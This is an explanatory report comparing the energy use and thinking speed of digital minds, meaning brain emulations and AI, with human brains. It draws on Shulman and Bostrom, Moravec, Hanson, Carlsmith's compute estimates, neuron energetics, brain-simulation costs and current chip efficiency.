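# Energy use and speed of digital minds compared with human brains

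## What is being compared

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It could be a copy of one person's brain or an artificial intelligence that engineers build from scratch. The term does not imply consciousness. Roboticists, philosophers and economists have compared such minds with human brains for several decades, mainly on energy use and speed of thought. If a computer could do a person's thinking faster and on less power than the person's body uses, a fixed supply of power and matter could support more minds than the number of people it supports today, or more years of life as those minds would count them.

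Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. In a shortage, they write, that would be a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds. Ten minds for twelve months make 120 mind-months, so in this example digital minds get 120 times as many mind-months as a human from the same energy.

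The example is hypothetical. Shulman and Bostrom did not measure the ratio or derive it from any machine's figures, and they do not specify what the human's energy budget includes, which greatly affects how much power each digital mind would get. If the budget covers only food, 2,000 kilocalories a day is about 100 watts, and each digital mind would get a 120th of that, or 0.8 watts, while a human brain alone uses roughly 20. If the budget also covers heating, transport and industry, it might be nearer 10,000 watts in a rich country, and each digital mind could draw 83.

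*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Shulman and Bostrom call it "plausible" that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive, but cite no source and give little argument beyond an implicit appeal to falling hardware prices. The essay adds that people who speculate about the long-term future often assume the same thing, and that somebody should check the evidence.

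### Two kinds of digital mind, and the units

To make a brain emulation, engineers would scan a particular brain and simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An AI built from scratch needs to resemble a brain only in ability. This difference affects the resources each needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain would fit in less than 10^15 bits of storage, but he allowed another thousand times as much for a simulated body and surroundings, without which he thought a human mind would not stay sane. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, reasoned that an equally intelligent AI could do without the simulated body and so would probably need less. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so all measurements of working systems with anything like human abilities come from AI built from scratch.

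Energy, measured in joules, is the total a task uses, and power, measured in watts (joules per second), is the rate of use. A mind that draws 20 watts for an hour uses 72,000 joules. If it ran a thousand times faster and its hardware's power rose in proportion, it would do the same work in 3.6 seconds at 20,000 watts. It would need a much larger power supply but would still use 72,000 joules.

Computer engineers count work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as 2.5 × 1.7, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s while using 1,000 watts performs 10^12 operations per joule.

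The energy needed for a task depends on how many operations the task takes, as well as how many operations the hardware performs per joule. Suppose one program summarises a contract in 10^16 operations, and a second needs 10^18 but runs on a chip that performs ten times as many operations per joule. The second program still uses ten times as much energy. Neurons do not perform FLOP, so any figure for the brain's energy per operation relies on an estimated conversion. Comparing energy per finished task avoids this conversion, but it works only for tasks that the person and the machine do equally well.

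A brain-equivalent is the computing rate assumed to be enough to match one human brain's task performance. This report uses a central value of 10^15 FLOP/s and a range of 10^13 to 10^17, which is about as wide as the gap between the early estimates by Moravec and Bostrom. A machine that does 10^18 FLOP/s amounts to 1,000 brain-equivalents at the central value, 100,000 at the low end of the range, and 10 at the high end.

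Subjective speed-up is the number of seconds of human-equivalent thinking that a mind does in one second of clock time. At a speed-up of 1,000, a year of thinking takes 8.8 hours. Moravec imagined hardware fast enough to run a subjective year in one real second, a speed-up of about 31.5 million.

### The argument in premises

The authors who make this case seldom set it out step by step. Put together from their writings, it has six premises.

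1. Some finite amount of computation suffices for a human-like mind.
2. Machines can do that computation for little energy.
3. A digital mind needs little upkeep beyond the energy for its computation.
4. A digital mind can run faster than a brain.
5. Time in a life counts at the mind's own rate, and not by the clock on the wall.
6. Physics leaves room for computers far more efficient than today's.

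The conclusion is that the same amount of power and matter could support far more minds, or far more lived time, in digital than in biological form.

The conclusion is about well-being per unit of resource, which is easily confused with total well-being. The forum essay accuses Shulman and Bostrom of confusing the two. They list the ease of copying software among their reasons for expecting digital minds to turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency. Fast copying shows that there may be very many digital minds, but it isn't evidence that they would, individually or together, get more well-being out of a joule than people do.

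Premises 2, 3, 4 and 6, on energy, upkeep, speed and physical limits, are empirical, and engineers and physicists can investigate them. Premise 5 is philosophical, though it is related to a disputed empirical question about how long a sped-up experience would seem to last. Premise 1 is partly empirical and partly philosophical. Researchers can measure how much computation it takes to match what a person can do, but nobody has found a way to measure whether the result would have experiences. In arguing that we may be living in a simulation, Bostrom (2003) explicitly assumed that subjective experience would arise if a computer replicated the computational processes of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. He called this version of the thesis "quite widely accepted". In *The Simulation Argument*, a popular account of the same reasoning, he wrote that once this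 is granted, the remaining difficulty "appears to be merely technical".

Philosophers dispute whether digital minds would be conscious. Some defend theories on which consciousness depends on biology, so no computer is conscious, however well it performs. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, published by 80,000 Hours, reports that few experts agreed with him. It says that such models are unlikely to have good or bad experiences to any significant degree, but that the question can't be dismissed. Shulman and Bostrom assume that an AI with the right architecture could be conscious. Premises 2 to 4 can be tested without settling any of this, because an engineer can measure the energy a computer uses on a task, add up what the machine needs besides electricity, and time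 the work.

The premises on computation, energy and upkeep combine in a short formula:

lived seconds per joule = E ÷ (B × (1 + u))

E is the number of operations the machine actually performs per joule, B is the brain-equivalent in operations per second, and u is the energy for upkeep as a fraction of the energy for thinking. A person who runs on 100 watts of food gets 0.01 lived seconds per joule. To do 120 times better, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example, a digital mind must get 1.2 lived seconds per joule. With no upkeep and a brain-equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, the hardware would have to perform 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule. Because the brain-equivalent is uncertain, that target ranges from 1.2 × 10^13 to 1.2 × 10^17. If the human budget is 10,000 watts instead, the target is a hundred times lower for any brain-equivalent.

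Subjective speed-up does not appear in the formula because a mind that runs twice as fast lives twice as much per second but also draws twice the power, as long as the energy per operation stays the same. Speed does increase lived time per calendar year, and it may also save matter. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains why with two emulations, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing hardware but roughly the same memory, since she has only one brain's contents to store. By the same logic, one mind running at a thousand times human speed needs about a thousandth of the memory that a thousand minds at ordinary speed need.

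### Who made the argument

Moravec came to the subject out of frustration while working on computer vision in the early 1970s. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his mainframe had far too little power for stereoscopic sight, let alone for the work of a whole nervous system. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec went on to estimate how much computing a brain does, which led him to ask what would happen once machines had that much power.

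His best-known answer is a thought experiment in Moravec (1989), *After Life*, which he adapted from his book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, until the mind runs wholly on a computer. The patient then turns the computer's "speed" control from slow to fast and thinks a thousand times faster, with time to work out the equations of motion of a dropped object while it falls. Moravec expected this because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while electronic components even then switched billions of times. He thought a thousandfold speed-up might leave a person incapacitated by boredom, and supposed that one of the first things an uploaded human would do is edit the boredom out.

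Bostrom discussed estimates of the brain's computing power in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) later gave the most quoted illustrations of speed. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in seconds, writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and watches a falling teacup descend over "several hours". The teacup figure is too high for a fall of one metre, which takes 0.45 seconds, or about 75 minutes for the emulation. Bostrom also writes that an emulation at a million times human speed would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours at that speed would give the emulation 913 years, which is close to a millennium of work if it never rests.

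In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", become cheap to make, and uses standard economics and engineering to work out how they would live. His typical em, a "kilo-em", runs at a thousand times human speed. He argues that the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed over a very wide range, probably from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. He also expects ems on special energy-saving hardware to use much less energy than human brains do at the same speed, and to spend about as much on renting that hardware as on energy and cooling. If he is right about the rent, a comparison in joules alone covers only about half of what a digital mind costs to run. In his scenario, competition pushes em wages down to near the cost of hardware and utilities, but ems need not suffer hunger, sickness or exhaustion.

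Hanson's results depend on his assumption that ems will arrive before AI built from scratch reaches human level. He judged that such AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, objects in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that Hanson also tacitly assumes ems are just as human as we are. Caplan thinks an author who was really agnostic about this would have given half the book to biological humans. His objection does not affect Hanson's estimates of cost and speed, which would be the same for an em with no inner life.

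Shulman and Bostrom applied these ideas to ethics in a 2020 draft, later published as a chapter of the Oxford collection *Rethinking Moral Status* (Shulman and Bostrom 2021). The chapter lists nine ways digital minds might get more well-being from resources than humans can, including two that concern energy and speed.

Under "cost of living" they write that many digital minds will plausibly need less income than a human for the same standard of living. They expect the necessary hardware to cost far less than supporting a human brain and body. Beyond bare subsistence, they note that houses and vehicles tend to cost more than virtual goods that would meet a digital mind's equivalent needs, and that a digital mind need not suffer from pollution, disease or ageing. They conclude that the cost of a year of good life for a digital mind would "therefore likely fall far below" the cost for a human.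 These are all forecasts, mostly about money. They end with an example comparing one human-month with ten digital years, but give no calculation for it.

Processor clocks tick billions of times a second, millions of times faster than neurons fire, and electronic signals can travel much faster than nerve signals. In their passage on "subjective speed", Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, given enough hardware. Component speed doesn't translate directly into thinking speed, because a computer may take thousands of clock cycles to work out what a single neuron does next. Hanson allows for this in *Scales*, a chapter of his book, and still finds a millionfold speed-up feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

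Shulman and Bostrom then assert premise 5 outright. They say that if a digital mind fits thousands of subjective years into one calendar year, subjective time seems the correct measure of what it gains from a longer life. They add that running a mind faster requires spending more on hardware. The cost rises nearly in proportion to speed at first, then more steeply as the speed approaches the limits of the technology.

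## How much computation a human brain does

Lived seconds per joule depend heavily on the brain-equivalent, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers infer it from the brain's anatomy, from its energy supply, which they know best of the three, and from machines that do some of the same work.

### Where the brain's 20 watts go

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts this at a fifth of the body's resting energy use, although the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight. Goal-directed tasks raise the brain's consumption only about 5% above its resting level, so an hour of daydreaming uses nearly as much brain energy as an hour of algebra.

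The brain uses much of its energy to move electric charge. A neuron pumps charged atoms across its outer membrane to maintain a voltage, which takes energy even when the neuron isn't signalling. If incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief pulse that travels down a long fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At each synapse, the spike can release chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. The strength of this push is the synapse's weight. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses.

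In grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and synapses, about 70% of the energy goes to signalling. Jamadar and colleagues attribute 49% to transmission at synapses and only 9% to spikes, with the rest going to calcium movements and the recycling of chemical transmitters. Maintaining the resting voltage takes another 20%, and housekeeping about 11%. White matter, which is mostly long-distance wiring, uses only 18% of its energy for signalling and 58% for maintaining resting voltages.

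Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* that only about half of the brain's energy use is directly related to information processing. To find out where the rest goes, they blocked one process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding two parts of the cells' internal scaffolding accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use, and making fats for 18%. Making proteins used surprisingly little oxygen. An adult human brain may divide its energy differently.

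When comparing a brain with a computer, the brain's full 20 watts is a better figure than the half used for signalling. A neuron that stopped repairing itself would soon stop working, and a fair comparison also includes the power the computer uses for cooling and idle circuits.

The neuroscientists William Levy and Victoria Calvert divided the energy another way, between computation and communication. They counted the energy neurons use to combine their inputs as computation, and the energy they use to send signals over long distances, including spikes, as communication. In a preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), they estimated that communication used over 20 times as much energy as computation. In the published version, *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021),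 they revised their estimates to 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. These figures add up to far less than 20 watts partly because they cover only the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and count energy only after cells have converted glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers them.

The ratio depends heavily on what counts as computation. Using a narrower definition, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998% of the energy to communication, a ratio of 50,000 to 1. The 2021 audit has some independent support because it predicts a fact about anatomy. Levy and Calvert calculated that a neuron processes the most bits per joule when it has about 2,000 effective inputs (the number of synapses multiplied by the fraction of spikes that get through). This is close to the value they derived from data, but only when they include the energy used for both communication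 and computation.

The 0.1 watts covers only computation, so a digital mind does not have to match it. A computer also has to move data, and the brain's 86 billion neurons could not work together without communicating.

### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computation in FLOP/s from facts about the brain. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how much computation would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. He set aside whether such a system would be conscious, or would be the same person as someone whose brain it copied.

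His "mechanistic method" adds up the work of the brain's parts. The usual calculation multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse

Assuming 10^14 synapses, one spike per synapse every ten seconds and one FLOP per spike, the brain does the equivalent of 10^13 FLOP/s. With 10^15 synapses, one spike per second and 100 FLOP per spike, the estimate is 10^17 FLOP/s. One FLOP is enough to add a synapse's weight to a running total. A hundred could also cover modelling how the spike's effect rises and fades, and some of the computation that determines whether the receiving neuron fires.

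Neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, but they average one spike per second or less, and the brain doesn't have enough energy for a much higher average. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, cites a calculation that an average above 3.1 spikes per second would take more energy than the brain normally consumes. The brain has enough energy for only about 1% of its neurons to be firing at any moment.

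Several older estimates ignored this constraint. Bostrom's 1998 figure of 10^17 operations per second assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. With 1 signal per second instead of 100, the same calculation gives about 2.5 × 10^15. Carlsmith found about a dozen published estimates of this type, ranging from 10^12 to 10^17, and traced most of the spread to different assumptions about synapse counts and firing rates. Their rough agreement is weak evidence because they all count spikes arriving at synapses, and would all be wrong if that method is mistaken.

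The "functional method" estimates how much computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that doing the retina's job takes 10^9 calculations per second, and multiplied by about 100,000 to get 10^14 for the whole brain. The engineer Eric Drexler compared the brain with deep-learning systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text, and concluded in 2019 that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight. The retina may not be typical of the brain, and nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, so it is hard to say how much of it an image classifier replaces. Some newer neural-network models of retinal cells also need far more computation than Moravec's figure implies.

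Using the "communication method", AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, estimated that between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 signals per second travel along the brain's connections. The few computers it examined made about 1.7 billion comparable transfers per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s of computation. If brains had the same ratio, they would do between 10^16 and about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That assumption is doubtful, because Levy and Calvert's audit suggests that evolution traded communication against computation under particular constraints. Carlsmith reports the estimate but did not vet it.

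His "limit method" estimates an upper bound. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature must release at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, the Landauer limit. A brain using 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP that a computer would need to do the same work, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s must be enough. Sandberg gives an upper bound of 1.6 × 10^22, but he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the correct value for body temperature.

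That assumption is the weak point, because a physical process might erase few bits and still take many FLOP to reproduce on a digital machine. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling. The requirement may be much lower. Sandberg cites work on a simple model neuron that loses about one bit of information per spike. At one spike per neuron per second, the whole brain would lose 10^11 bits per second, about one 70-billionth of the ceiling.

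| Method | What it starts from | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | synapses, firing rates, work per signal | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | machines that replace part of the brain | about 10^14 to 10^15, with some higher |
| Communication | signals sent per second | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | energy supply and the Landauer limit | at most about 7 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. He also suspects that he consulted too many experts who favour low estimates.

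Even if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough computation to match a human brain, better algorithms could need less. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only bridge available to study is made of steel. Studying it might show that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but not whether a better design could use only 20,000. A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s could also fail to match the brain because it has too little memory or can't move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith assumes that these other resources are adequate. In practice they often aren't, which increases the energy that real machines use.

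### Why experts disagree

Some neuroscientists start from simple models that have had some success, and ask for evidence that anything more is necessary. Others start from the complexity of the living cell, and ask for evidence that a modeller can safely leave any of it out. The available data rarely provide either kind of evidence, so both groups tend to end up near where they began.

Dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs, are the most important case. A simple model adds up all the inputs, but in a real neuron a branch can respond to particular combinations of inputs before anything reaches the cell body. The effect on the estimate depends on how finely one models the cell. Sandberg gives figures for two standard neuron models. Simulating one millisecond takes 13 FLOP with Eugene Izhikevich's simplified model and 1,200 with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which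 tracks the flow of ions. For 10^11 neurons, each treated as a single compartment, Izhikevich's model needs 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s and Hodgkin–Huxley 1.2 × 10^17. If each of about 8 × 10^14 synapses needs its own Hodgkin–Huxley compartment, the total is about 10^21 FLOP/s, within a factor of seven of the energy ceiling.

In 2005, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a cruder estimate of 10^19 calculations per second. He allowed 1,000 calculations per arriving spike to cover interactions in dendrites, and assumed far more synaptic events than the energy budget suggests. With 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes per second, the same allowance gives 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second.

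Dendrites may also save energy on communication, because a neuron needn't send signals elsewhere for work that a branch does locally. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* proposes adding active dendrites to artificial neural networks for this reason. If this is what dendrites are for, a computer whose communication takes a different amount of energy might do the same tasks without copying dendrites.

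Learning adds computation because synapses keep changing. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes short-term changes, which take 10 to 100 milliseconds and alter how a synapse passes on a sequence of signals, from long-term changes, which take minutes to days. A program that updated 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every 10 to 100 milliseconds would make 10^15 to 10^17 updates per second, each taking perhaps several FLOP. It could avoid most of these updates by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. Long-term changes need far fewer updates, at most about 2 × 10^13 per second if each synapse is updated once a minute. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that learning, the time course of synaptic signals and firing decisions together take at least 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

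Glia are the brain's non-neuronal support cells. They supply neurons with energy, insulate their fibres and clear debris, and they may also help process information. The brain has roughly as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. If each of them needed as much computation as a neuron, the estimate would double, which is a small change when the range already spans a factor of 10,000. Glia would make a large difference only if the fine details of their internal chemistry mattered, and then the chemistry inside neurons presumably would too. The philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins as processors and got 10^21 calculations per second.

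Experiments have not settled which of these details matter. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. As of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. The difficulty lies in the methods as well as the shortage of data. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s, with perfect access to every transistor. They found interesting structure but could not work out how the chip processed information. If these techniques fail on a chip whose design engineers understand completely, their failure to explain the brain is poor evidence that the brain does more computation than Carlsmith estimates. It also doesn't show that the simple models are right.

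### Simulating a brain costs more than matching it

The estimates above concern matching the brain's performance on tasks. A brain emulation may also need to follow the brain's mechanisms closely, even where another program could do the same tasks with less computation. Carlsmith reports Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for different levels of detail. The power figures below assume a computer that performs 10^12 FLOP per joule.

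| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | Power at 10^12 FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 kilowatt |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 | 1 megawatt |
| Concentrations of the chemicals of metabolism | 10^25 | 10 terawatts |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 10^31 watts |

Ten terawatts is about half of humanity's total energy use, and 10^31 watts is more than 20,000 times the output of the Sun. The estimates are very rough. Carlsmith points out that the 10^18 for spiking neurons seems inconsistent with the method used for the other rows, since the inputs he quotes multiply to 10^19. When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism, a range that spans a factor of ten million in computation.

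The largest brain simulations have used simplified neurons. In 2009 IBM simulated a network of a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, about the scale of a cat's cortex. According to *AHaH Computing*, a paper on hardware that adapts as it runs, the machine had 147,456 processors and drew 2.9 megawatts, and simulating a human cortex in real time the same way would take over 7 gigawatts. In 2013 a Japanese and German team simulated 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses on Japan's K computer. Simulating one second of brain activity took about 40 minutes, which is about 2,400 times slower than real time.

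Later projects report more neurons, but neuron counts are a poor guide to a simulation's size. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes networks of 15 billion neurons on 1,000 graphics processors, with only 100 incoming synapses per neuron, whereas a neuron in the cortex may have around 10,000. That makes 1.5 trillion synapses, about a seventh of the K computer's total. The related paper *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) explains why modellers limit the number of synapses. More synapses take more memory and so need more processors, which spend more time exchanging spikes. Each neuron also has more signals to add up. By 2024 the project had reached 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 processors, which is still only about 560 synapses per neuron.

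Other groups have used their computing power to simulate neurons in detail. In 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and its Japanese partners used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a whole mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, modelling the neurons' shapes and electrical properties. Simulating one second of activity took about half a minute, which is very fast for such a detailed model.

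The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reconstruct a mouse brain in biological detail, provides the clearest energy figures. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, report that the project's computer drew 270 kilowatts and took more than 8 hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. That is about 7.8 billion joules (2,160 kilowatt-hours). *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* estimates that a mouse brain has 75 million neurons and uses about 15 milliwatts. At that rate, 10 million neurons would use 2 milliwatts, or 0.002 joules per second. The simulation therefore used about 4 trillion times as much energy as the tissue it modelled.

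The same calculation for the K computer gives a smaller ratio, about 76 billion. At its full-load power of about 12.7 megawatts, it used 30 billion joules to simulate one second of activity in 1.73 billion neurons. That is 2% of the neurons in a human brain, and 2% of a brain would use 0.4 joules in a second. The K computer was the older machine, but the neurons it simulated were much simpler.

### Would brain-like AI need impossible amounts of energy?

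The neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan use the Blue Brain figures to argue that a superintelligent AI is highly unlikely on present kinds of hardware. They reason that intelligence is the product of a very large number of computations, and that a machine can equal human intelligence only by performing computations of the same complexity at the same rate. They accept that the machine need not copy the brain's structure, but say that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out". They compare this to pulling a cart a given distance, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it.

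To find the energy cost, they scale Blue Brain's 270 kilowatts from 10 million neurons to the 10^11 of a human brain, which gives 2.7 gigawatts. They compare this with 12 watts for a real brain and put the difference in efficiency at 9 × 10^8. Since the simulation ran 30,000 times slower than life, they multiply by 30,000 and get 2.7 × 10^13. This goes into what they call the Erasi equation:

power of a superintelligence = power of a brain × relative inefficiency of computers × number of brains to match × margin of superiority

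The estimate uses a margin of 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. An AI would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts to outdo all 8 billion living humans, and 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, to outdo a single human.

Stiefel and Coggan made an arithmetic error. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8, a quarter of their figure, so their later results are about four times too high. Correcting this doesn't change the conclusion, because 200 times America's generating capacity is just as unattainable. They also allow that leaving out precise biological detail might reduce the power needed by a factor of 1,000, but say this would not solve the problem. With both that reduction and the correction, however, simulating a single brain would take about 2.4 × 10^11 watts, a fifth of American capacity. The country could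 generate that much, though it would still be an absurd amount of power for one mind.

Their premise about equal computation matters far more. Stiefel and Coggan report that the Blue Brain simulation required about 1.46 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Sustained for 8 hours and scaled to a human brain, that is roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP for each simulated second, which is 400 million times Carlsmith's central estimate and about 60 times the ceiling from the limit method. Simulation software seldom uses its processors fully, so the actual number of operations may have been much lower. But if the figure is anywhere near right, most of those operations went on tracking the physics of cells, which a brain doesn't have to compute. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, the same computer at the same efficiency would need about 185 kilowatts to match a human brain in real time. That is 9,000 times what the brain uses, though an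 office building can draw as much.

Sandberg had replied to a similar argument seven years earlier. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would require more than 10 terawatts, against 10 watts for the brain. He estimated that closing the gap would take 40 doublings in efficiency, or about 120 years. Sandberg calculated that, at the average efficiency of computers then in use, 10 terawatts implied 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than almost any published estimate for the brain. A good graphics processor of the time used about 0.04 billionths of a joule per FLOP, or 40 kilowatts at 10^15 FLOP/s. Sandberg wrote that assuming a number of operations per second and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want".

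Sandberg's main objection also applies to the ox and the cart. Physics sets the minimum work needed to pull a cart along a given road, but a mental task has no fixed amount of computation. In his example, sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person's brain represents each item slowly and redundantly, with a great many neurons firing at every step, whereas the computer handles the items directly. An AI built from scratch might similarly work with high-level representations without simulating the billions of neural firings beneath them. He adds that artificial networks can use mathematical operations that neurons could at best approximate, and that special-purpose chips can save another factor of 10 to 100.

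Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this reply. They exclude clever code as a "shortcut", and in 2023 they did not accept fluent text or success in narrow domains as evidence of human-like intelligence, which in their view requires agency and adaptation. Sorting a list takes few operations, but it is a narrow task, and running a laboratory or raising a child might take far more. Still, they assume without argument that general ability needs as many operations as a biophysical simulation. Language models write working programs and translate between languages without simulating any neurons, so at least some demanding cognitive work doesn't need that many operations.

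Chiel and colleagues, including Coggan, restated the argument in 2026. They write that the energy needed for "mimicking the human brain" would be orders of magnitude above the annual energy output of the United States, again using the Blue Brain figures. They list features that artificial networks leave out, including dendrites, glia and short-term changes in synapses, and argue for more research on hardware inspired by biology. Taken as a claim about mimicking a brain on conventional computers, this is much easier to defend than the 2023 conclusion about superintelligence. The omissions would matter for AI in general only if human-level performance depends on the omitted features.

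Sandberg's argument implies that the brain's energy use is a poor guide to how much energy AI must use. He writes that systems far less efficient than the brain, or far more efficient, might do the same mental tasks, and that nobody can say which until they understand intelligence. The argument is of little help with brain emulation. Sandberg notes that emulation makes sense for people who want to copy existing brains for their individuality, and such a copy must include whatever detail preserves it. If that takes 10^18 FLOP/s, and an AI needs only 10^15, the emulation's hardware must be 1,000 times as efficient as the AI's to provide the same amount of experienced time per joule.

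## Energy per operation and per task today

An Nvidia H100, a chip many AI companies use, draws several hundred watts, and a brain draws about 20. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) points out in *More than MACs* that this comparison ignores how much work each does. The chip may be answering many people at once, while the brain holds one conversation. A fair comparison divides energy by work, and the result depends on whether work is measured in operations, words or finished tasks.

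### Operations

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a preprint on how much machine thinking different energy supplies could support, collects efficiency figures for current hardware. The table compares them with figures for the brain.

| Hardware | Numbers used | Operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, a US supercomputer | 64-bit | 5.9 × 10^10 | sustained, from a benchmark |
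| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 16-bit | 4 × 10^12 | rated peak |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 8-bit | 2 × 10^13 | rated peak |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4-bit | 4 × 10^13 | rated peak |
| Nvidia R200 (2026) | 4-bit | 2.5 × 10^13 | rated peak |
| AI chips on real workloads | 16-bit or shorter | 10^12 | sustained, estimated |
| Human brain | not applicable | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 | inferred |

The values in the brain's row come from dividing the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s by 20 watts, so they are as uncertain as the brain-equivalent. The central value of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 5 × 10^13 operations per joule.

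Much of the variation between the machines comes from the length of the numbers they use. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Chips use less energy to multiply and move short numbers. Physicists simulating an explosion usually need long numbers, but neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding. The last two B200 figures may be too high by a factor of about two. Sharma writes that each halving of precision doubles to quadruples efficiency, yet his B200 figure rises fivefold between 16-bit and 8-bit.

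The R200 is newer than the B200 but does no better on rated operations per joule, because it draws around 2 kilowatts, compared with about 1 for the B200. Its advantage is that it can read data from memory faster, at about 22 terabytes per second compared with 8 for the B200. This should bring real workloads closer to the rated peak.

Real workloads fall well short of that peak. The B200's rating of 4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16 bits assumes "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. This normally doubles the figure, so a workload without such zeros gets at most 2 × 10^12. Clusters of these chips then reach only 45–55% of their theoretical throughput, according to Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, mainly because processors wait for data and for each other. That leaves about 10^12 operations per joule if the chips draw full power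 throughout. Cooling and supporting equipment reduce this further, while 8-bit arithmetic raises it. Sharma also uses 10^12 as a sustained figure for 2026, though he presents it as a defensible assumption, not a measurement.

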